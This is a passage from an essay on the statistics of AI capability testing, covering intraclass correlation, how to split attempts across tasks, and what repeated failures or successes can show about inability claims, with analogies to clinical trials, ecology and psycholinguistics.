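*A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* warns that a trialist who assumes too low an ICC can end up with a seriously underpowered trial. That wastes money and may hide a useful treatment, but the trialist can estimate the ICC again from the finished trial and widen the confidence interval. A tester whose model fails every attempt can't re-estimate the ICC from the results, so if the borrowed ICC is too low, the bound will stay too low as well.

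Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well borrowing works for AI models. One test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, with the repositories as clusters. Results for many earlier systems are public. Qiu estimated ρ from ten randomly chosen systems and predicted how much more a score would vary if a tester took 40 tasks from a few repositories instead of from the whole set. For a typical system among the other 119, the prediction was within 3% as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

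This is encouraging, but ICCs varied widely between systems, with most between 0.007 and 0.073. After Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, the median fell from 0.034 to 0.012. Much of the resemblance within a repository therefore came from its tasks being similarly hard, so an ICC from one mix of difficulties may be wrong for another. Qiu also included only systems that solved between 10% and 90% of the tasks, so the result is not direct evidence about a system that solves none.

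A second test came closer to measuring whether any attempt succeeds. Qiu generated repeated answers to variants of grade-school mathematics questions and looked at the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. The pilot estimates of ρ for this measure ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, depending on which questions were in the pilot. When Qiu used these estimates to widen 95% confidence intervals, the intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with 20 question templates and 76% with ten. The same method worked well for the average success rate of single attempts. Qiu suggests that the pilots may have been too small. A larger pilot helped somewhat, but the intervals still contained the true score less than 95% of the time.

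Researchers often have to borrow an ICC from easier tasks, because the model has some successes on those. The borrowed ICC could easily be too high. If no task in a population has a success rate above 10%, the ICC in that population cannot exceed 0.1, because the rates cannot differ enough. An ICC of 0.5 requires at least some tasks that the model solves half of the time or more. GPT-4o did have a lower ICC on the hardest GAIA questions than on the easier ones.

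The bound would move back towards 0.3% if ρ were close to zero for very hard tasks, but assuming this means assuming that the population contains no tasks the model can solve fairly often, which is close to the inability claim itself. A tester would need an independent reason, such as evidence that every task depends on a step at which the model has failed in many other settings. Without one, the bound for a borrowed ICC of about 0.5 seems a better basis for a decision than the bound for 0.1.

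### More tasks or more attempts

The same 1,000 attempts support a much stronger claim if the tester spreads them over 100 tasks, ten per task. For ρ = 0.2, the bound falls from 2.2% to about 0.6%. The next table compares several ways of dividing attempts, assuming a beta distribution and no successes.

| Tasks × attempts per task | Total attempts | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ near 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
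| 10 × 10 | 100 | 5.5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10 × 100 | 1,000 | 2.2% | 5.7% | 26% |
| 10 × 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.3% | 4.0% | 26% |
| 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Using more tasks lowers the bound and makes it depend less on assumptions that the tester can't check. With one attempt at each of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks, the simple formula is exact and ρ does not matter. With 100 tasks, ρ still matters, but the bound can only fall between 0.3% and 3.0%. The shape of the distribution also matters less with 100 tasks than with ten. At ρ = 0.2, the least favourable distribution raises the bound from 0.56% to 0.67% with 100 tasks, but triples it with ten.

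However, creating a new task usually takes resources. Suppose it takes as many as running C attempts. Another attempt per task is worth running as long as it adds more to W, per unit of resources, than the task and its earlier attempts have added on average.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* gives a formula, equivalent to √[C(1 − ρ)/ρ], for the best number of attempts per task when estimating an average score. The table compares this number with the best number for lowering the upper bound when every attempt fails.

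| Cost of a task, in attempts | ICC (ρ) | Best number for an average | Best number for the upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.2 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 52 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 6 | 20 |

Repeated attempts are therefore more useful for an inability claim than for a leaderboard. If tasks are expensive enough, a hundred attempts at each can be sensible, even though they would add almost nothing to the precision of an average. These numbers depend on the beta distribution, which always includes some tasks that the model solves very rarely. If tasks are instead either solvable or unsolvable and ρ is 0.5, the model solves the solvable ones at least half the time, and five attempts would reveal about 97% of them.

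Veterinarians plan surveys in a similar way when they want to know whether a disease has reached an area. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calculates how many cattle to test to detect the virus if at least 5% of herds are infected and at least 30% of the animals in an infected herd carry it. The plan requires testing nine animals in each of 62 herds. All nine animals from an infected herd would be free of the virus only about 4% of the time, so it is better to visit another herd than to test more animals in the same one. *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan*, for surveys of villages and animals in India, also allows for tests that miss some infections. Someone testing an AI model would need a similar allowance for a grader that misses some successes.

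The veterinary approach lets a tester state a bound without choosing an ICC. If the model succeeds on a task at least 3% of the time, 100 attempts have at least a 95% chance of producing a success. If 100 attempts at each of ten tasks produce no successes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds at least 3% of the time on at most 27% of tasks. If ten attempts at each of 100 tasks produce no successes, the bound is 11%, although ten attempts are much more likely to miss the model's ability to do any particular task. The bound doesn't cover tasks with success rates below the chosen threshold, which matter if someone can retry thousands of times.

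Repeats are also useful when the tester cares only about a fixed set of tasks. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) plan five runs of each of 880 coding tasks, but can carry out only 1,100 of these 4,400 runs. They run every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If the two runs of a task nearly always agree, the skipped runs probably would have agreed too, so the confidence interval can be narrower. A tester with one run per task could not have known whether the other four would have had the same result. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this method gave a narrower interval on average than choosing runs at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The interval covers only the score on the 4,400 planned runs.

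A tester can vary the prompt instead of repeating it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyses scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In one version of the analysis, differences between questions accounted for 71.4% of the variation, and terms involving the prompt accounted for 6.1%. Moving the budget from repeats to more questions and prompts roughly halved the error. For a claim that a model can't do a task, a hundred attempts spread across twenty prompts are likely to be more informative than a hundred with one prompt, because a single badly worded prompt could make every attempt fail.

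Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also give a formula for the number of failures a tester needs when testing milestones separately. Suppose the tester wants 95% confidence that a model has at most a 1% chance of completing a four-milestone task in 1,000 tries, where each try is at a single milestone. If every failure sends the model back to the start, the tester needs 13 failures at each milestone, or 52 in total. If the model keeps its progress, the tester needs 1,069 at each, or nearly 4,300 in total. They show that, when the risk to be ruled out is very small, the test that needs the fewest attempts divides them equally among the milestones that the model is still unlikely to pass within the allowed number of tries.

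That calculation assumes that no attempt in real use is more likely to succeed than the success rates measured in the test, whatever happened before it. Correlation can break this assumption too. Suppose that every attempt succeeds in 1% of campaigns and every attempt fails in the rest. Separate tests of two milestones would find a 1% success rate at each, which suggests that a model allowed only two attempts would pass both in 1 of every 10,000 campaigns. It would actually pass both in 1 of every 100, because whenever the first attempt succeeds, the second does too.

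## What the tested tasks stand for

The upper bounds for a model that fails every attempt assume that the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks the claim covers. Capability tests rarely meet this assumption. An ecologist can pick random points along a depth contour, but testers mostly use whatever tasks somebody has managed to write. This is one of several ways the comparison with ecology and medicine could fail.

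### When attempts are the right replicates

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to fill in its twelve standard forms, and tests it 50 times on each. The company will never use another form, so its claim about the agent covers only these twelve. If the company repeated the study, the forms would stay the same and only the attempts would change. The 600 attempts can therefore measure the agent's average success rate on these forms quite precisely, and it would be wrong to say that the company had only twelve observations.

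Statisticians would call the forms a fixed effect, because anyone repeating the study would use the same twelve. An effect is random when the study includes only a sample of the possible cases and a repeat would use others. Winter and Grice (2021) apply the distinction to dialects in *Independence and generalizability in linguistics*. A linguist could use the same recordings for either purpose, but should treat dialect as fixed when comparing a few particular dialects and as random when generalizing across dialects.

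A high ICC does not determine whether to adjust for clusters either. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Abadie and colleagues showing that this depends on how researchers sampled the units and assigned treatments, not just on whether members of a cluster are alike. Even if attempts at one form nearly always had the same result, the company could still count attempts.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind NIST's announcement, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on similar ones. Miller's formula for the variance of a score, (V + W/K)/n, applies to generalized accuracy. The variance for benchmark accuracy is only W/(nK), because it excludes V, the variation between questions. It shrinks towards zero as the model answers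 each question more times. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST points out.

How much the choice matters depends on the questions. NIST describes two parts of the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. Compared with the argument questions, the models were more consistent on each table question, but their performance varied more from one question to the next, a difference the average score doesn't show. A tester interested in generalized accuracy would therefore gain relatively more from adding new questions about tables and from repeating the existing questions about arguments.

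Claims about a fixed suite seldom help anyone decide whether a model is dangerous, though. Evaluators test a model on ten invented servers to learn how it would perform on servers outside the test.

### Clark's argument about words

Psychologists argued about this a decade before Hurlbert's paper. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticized researchers who tested people on a small set of words and then drew conclusions about language. As Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) summarize the argument in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, words have peculiarities just as people do, but the standard analysis treated only the people as a sample.

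In an invented experiment, a researcher tests whether people recognize nouns faster than verbs by showing 20 of each to 100 people. In the language as a whole there is no difference. But some words are longer or rarer than others, so their average recognition times have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, and single responses vary around a word's average with a standard deviation of 150 milliseconds. The two lists will typically differ by about 13 milliseconds by chance, and because everyone sees the same lists, testing more people does not remove that difference. An analysis that treats only people as a sample has a standard error of 4.7 milliseconds, so it would give a significant result nearly half the time. With 1,000 people, it would do so about 82% of the time. This is Kroodsma's problem with the warbler recordings, except that the researcher has 20 items of each kind instead of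 one, which is still too few for the researcher to ignore the variation among them.

Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to estimate error rates for such experiments. In extreme cases, the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate, so the invented figures are plausible.

Clark's remedy combines two analyses. In one, the researcher averages each person's times and judges the difference between nouns and verbs against the variation among people. In the other, the researcher averages the times for each word and judges the difference against the variation among words. Each analysis gives an F statistic, which compares the size of the effect with chance variation. The combined statistic is

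min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂), or equivalently 1/min F′ = 1/F₁ + 1/F₂.

Since 1/F grows with chance variation, the second form shows that the method adds the noise from people to the noise from words.

Many psychologists thought min F′ too strict and accepted a result if F₁ and F₂ were each significant. Suppose that both equal 6, each with 20 error degrees of freedom. Each P value is about .02, so the result passes, but min F′ is only 3, with 40 error degrees of freedom, and its P value is .09. Barr and colleagues found that requiring two significant tests produces more false positives the more the effect varies across people and words. The critics of min F′ also had a point, because Forster and Dickinson found it very conservative when words differ little.

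Tasks are more like the words in a psychology experiment than like ponds or villages. In both cases, the researcher picks the items, can reuse them indefinitely, and collects most of the data by repeating them. A capability test is simpler in one respect, because a claim about one named model needs to generalize only over tasks, while psychologists have to generalize over both people and words.

Raaijmakers (1999) wrote in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that Clark's critique profoundly affected how psychologists analysed such experiments. Most now use mixed-effects models, which can treat both people and words as samples. These models help only if the analyst includes the right kinds of variation. Barr and colleagues give the example of cats that each try two cat food recipes. Some cats eat more than others whichever recipe they get, and some prefer one recipe.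 A model that allows for differences in appetite but not in preference can still have a very high false-positive rate.

The same can happen when a tester compares two prompts on ten tasks, with 100 attempts per prompt on each task. Suppose neither prompt is better on average, but the difference between their success rates varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the model succeeds about half the time, an analysis that accounts only for the difficulty of each task would find a significant difference in about 26% of such tests. With 1,000 attempts per prompt on each task, the rate would be about 67%.

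### Tasks that people wrote

A sceptic might reply to Clark that nobody chooses tasks at random, so calling them a random effect describes a sampling procedure that never took place. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about average scores in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. Averaging over a benchmark's prompts treats them as a random sample from some real-world distribution, which they generally are not.

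They add that the relevant distribution depends on the use. Suppose a model solves 90% of a suite's web server tasks and 10% of its internal network tasks. The right average is 74% for someone whose work is four fifths web servers and one fifth internal networks, and 26% for someone with the opposite mix. They also found that performance was correlated across prompts, partly because some prompts had similar meanings and partly because models failed at common points. Accounting for these correlations changed the ranking of models on major benchmarks.

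I think the sceptic is right about the sampling, and no formula can fix it. The random-effects calculation gives the uncertainty that would remain if the tasks had been a random sample, but it can't show that they resemble one. Generalized accuracy has the same limit, because the benchmark determines which questions count as similar. If every task in a suite takes under an hour and a program can check the answer, then the similar tasks are also short and easy to check, and they don't include intrusions that take weeks.

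The comparison with medicine is weakest here. Trialists seldom recruit a random sample of villages either, but they assign treatments at random, so even an unrepresentative set of villages allows a valid test of whether the treatment worked there. A test of a single model has no treatments to assign, so random assignment cannot make any part of its conclusion valid if the tasks are unrepresentative.

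The choice of tasks can also bias the result in either direction. Writers may leave out tasks they cannot grade, which may be the hardest ones, or keep a task because current models fail it. A writer who deliberately covers a wide range may produce a more representative suite than a random draw of the same size. But the reader then has to trust the writer's judgment, which the scores cannot confirm.

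Making a hundred attempts at each of ten tasks doesn't make the tasks more representative of a capability, so this problem is no reason to go back to counting attempts. *The generalizability crisis*, an essay by the psychologist Yarkoni, describes a similar habit in psychology. Most researchers don't treat stimuli, tasks or research sites as random, although they clearly intend to generalize over them, and they often make sweeping claims.

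A better way to support an inability claim is to argue from the steps a harmful project needs. Suppose there are four routes for breaking into a certain kind of network, each with six steps. The model cannot break in alone if every route includes a step it cannot do. The tester therefore doesn't need a random sample of hacking tasks, only convincing failures on one step per route, and a single step can count for every route that includes it. A failure is more convincing if the tested version of the step was easier than the real one, for example because nobody was monitoring the server.

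This argument depends on expert judgment, as Oksanen's did when he asked ecologists to rule out local causes. The experts may overlook a route, or a person may be able to do the one step that stops the model. Experts may also misjudge which version of a step is easier. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST reports only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and how hard the questions were for the 22 models tested. Testers can partly check which version is easier by giving both to models that sometimes succeed. They can also ask a second team to write tasks for the same step without seeing the first set. If the two sets produce very different scores, the result depended heavily on who wrote the tasks.

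### What one success can show

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that one model completed an attack on a range, a practice network built for such tests, in 3 of 10 attempts. It would be a mistake to dismiss this result as a single experimental unit, as a strict reader of Hurlbert might.

An ecologist who fertilizes one lake needs other lakes for comparison because algae sometimes bloom in unfertilized ones. An attack on a network doesn't happen on its own, so if the grader checked the result properly, the only plausible explanation for a finished attack is that the model can carry it out. One success would have been enough to show this. The other two help rule out a grading error and give a rough estimate of how often the model succeeds, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%.

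The result is therefore strong evidence of the model's ability on that range. It does not show what share of other networks the model could break into. For that question, the range counts as one unit whether the model succeeds three times or ten.

Now suppose all ten attempts had failed. A model with a true success rate of 30% on this range would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, so the tester could reasonably exclude a rate that high under those test conditions. A model with a 10% success rate would do so about 35% of the time. The ten failures would give the tester only one network as evidence for a claim about networks in general.

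A failure also has many possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, or it may have had bad luck, too little time or a poor prompt. A genuine success shows that the model can do that task. No number of failures can prove that it can't, though they can make success rates above some level implausible under the conditions of the test.

Because of this asymmetry, the word "pseudoreplication" can mislead when applied to a model test. Repeated successes on one task may be very good evidence for a modest claim, but the same number of failures is much weaker evidence for the broad claim that developers usually want to make from failures.

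### Five long tasks

Even a large test suite can contain few long tasks. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's 2026 suite has 228 tasks, which would be a large number of villages for a cluster-randomized trial, but only five of those tasks take a person 16 hours or longer.

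For a claim about projects that take a person several days, the sample is at most five tasks. If a model failed all five, the upper bound on the share of such tasks it could solve would still be 45%, with tasks as the units. If it solved three, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 15% to 95%. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The other 223 tasks can still contribute through a curve that relates success to task length. If a model's success rate falls steadily from one-minute tasks to eight-hour ones, it is reasonable to expect an even lower rate at thirty hours. How much lower depends on the shape of the curve, and with only five long tasks the analyst can hardly check that shape at long lengths. Similarly, an ecologist who studied decomposition at 223 shallow spots and five deep ones would have weak evidence for a claim about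 the deep lake bed.

Bowyer and colleagues warn in *Position* (2025) that the usual confidence intervals fail on small benchmarks. This warning applies especially to suites that test dangerous capabilities, because they are often small and have even fewer tasks at the difficulty that matters. A report should therefore state how many tasks it has at that difficulty, next to the total.

Five long tasks may be more than enough to show that a model can do something. One verified success on a 20-hour task shows that the model can do that task, regardless of the shape of the curve or the number of other tasks.

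### An error that every task shares

A developer could object that this attention to counting misses the main risk, which is that testers fail to bring out what the model can do. This seems to me the most important objection, and it limits what even a large, well-chosen suite can show.

Suppose a model can solve 30% of a suite's tasks with a debugger, a tool for finding errors in programs, and none without one. Testers whose sandbox has no debugger draw 1,000 tasks at random, run each once and record no successes, so their upper bound on the success rate is 0.3%. That bound is correct for the model in that sandbox, but a user who gives the model a debugger would see a success rate of 30%, a hundred times the bound.

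In the formula for the variance of a score, we can represent this with an extra term, U, for the variation between test setups:

(V + W/K)/n + U.

Adding attempts or tasks doesn't reduce U, because every task shares the same setup. This analysis assumes the setup is equally likely to raise or lower scores, which is generous to the testers. A setup can make a capable model fail much more easily than it can make a model succeed at a task beyond its ability, so weak elicitation mostly lowers scores.

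Didenko and colleagues review evidence of a similar shared error in multiple-choice tests, where models tend to prefer certain answer letters or positions. In an experiment by Brucks and Toubia, GPT-4 chose a single position up to 92% of the time, and the researchers removed the bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt. If the scored answer is always in the same position, this preference shifts the whole score, and adding questions doesn't reduce the shift.

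Repeats don't help much either. In a model fitted by Žatuchin, raising the number of repeats from 1 to 20 increased a measure of how well scores generalize only from 0.347 to 0.365.

Comparisons between models are more robust. Didenko's group gave twenty models a test of cultural values and found that their ranking stayed roughly the same when the role, topic, language or temperature changed, even though scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale. This is only suggestive, because the test measured values rather than capabilities. But a claim that a model can't do something depends on its score, and a leaderboard that ranks models reliably could still understate what all of them can do.

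Hurlbert considered errors in analysing or interpreting an experiment less serious than errors in its design or execution, because the data can be reanalysed, but only repeating the experiment fully repairs a flaw in how it was designed or run. A tester who pooled attempts across tasks can correct the mistake using the number of successes on each task. But if the prompt was poor, the tester has to run the test again with a better one, because reanalysing the failures won't show what the model would have done.

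Testers can look for such errors before they rely on the result by including a few tasks of the same kind that the model is known to be able to do. If the model fails those, the setup is probably at fault. Passing them is weaker evidence that the setup is adequate, because a setup that works for easy tasks may lack something that the hard ones require. Testers can also ask several teams to develop prompts and tools independently. Each team then counts as one unit in judging whether the elicitation was good enough, however many tasks it runs, and teams that rely on the same published advice may not be independent.
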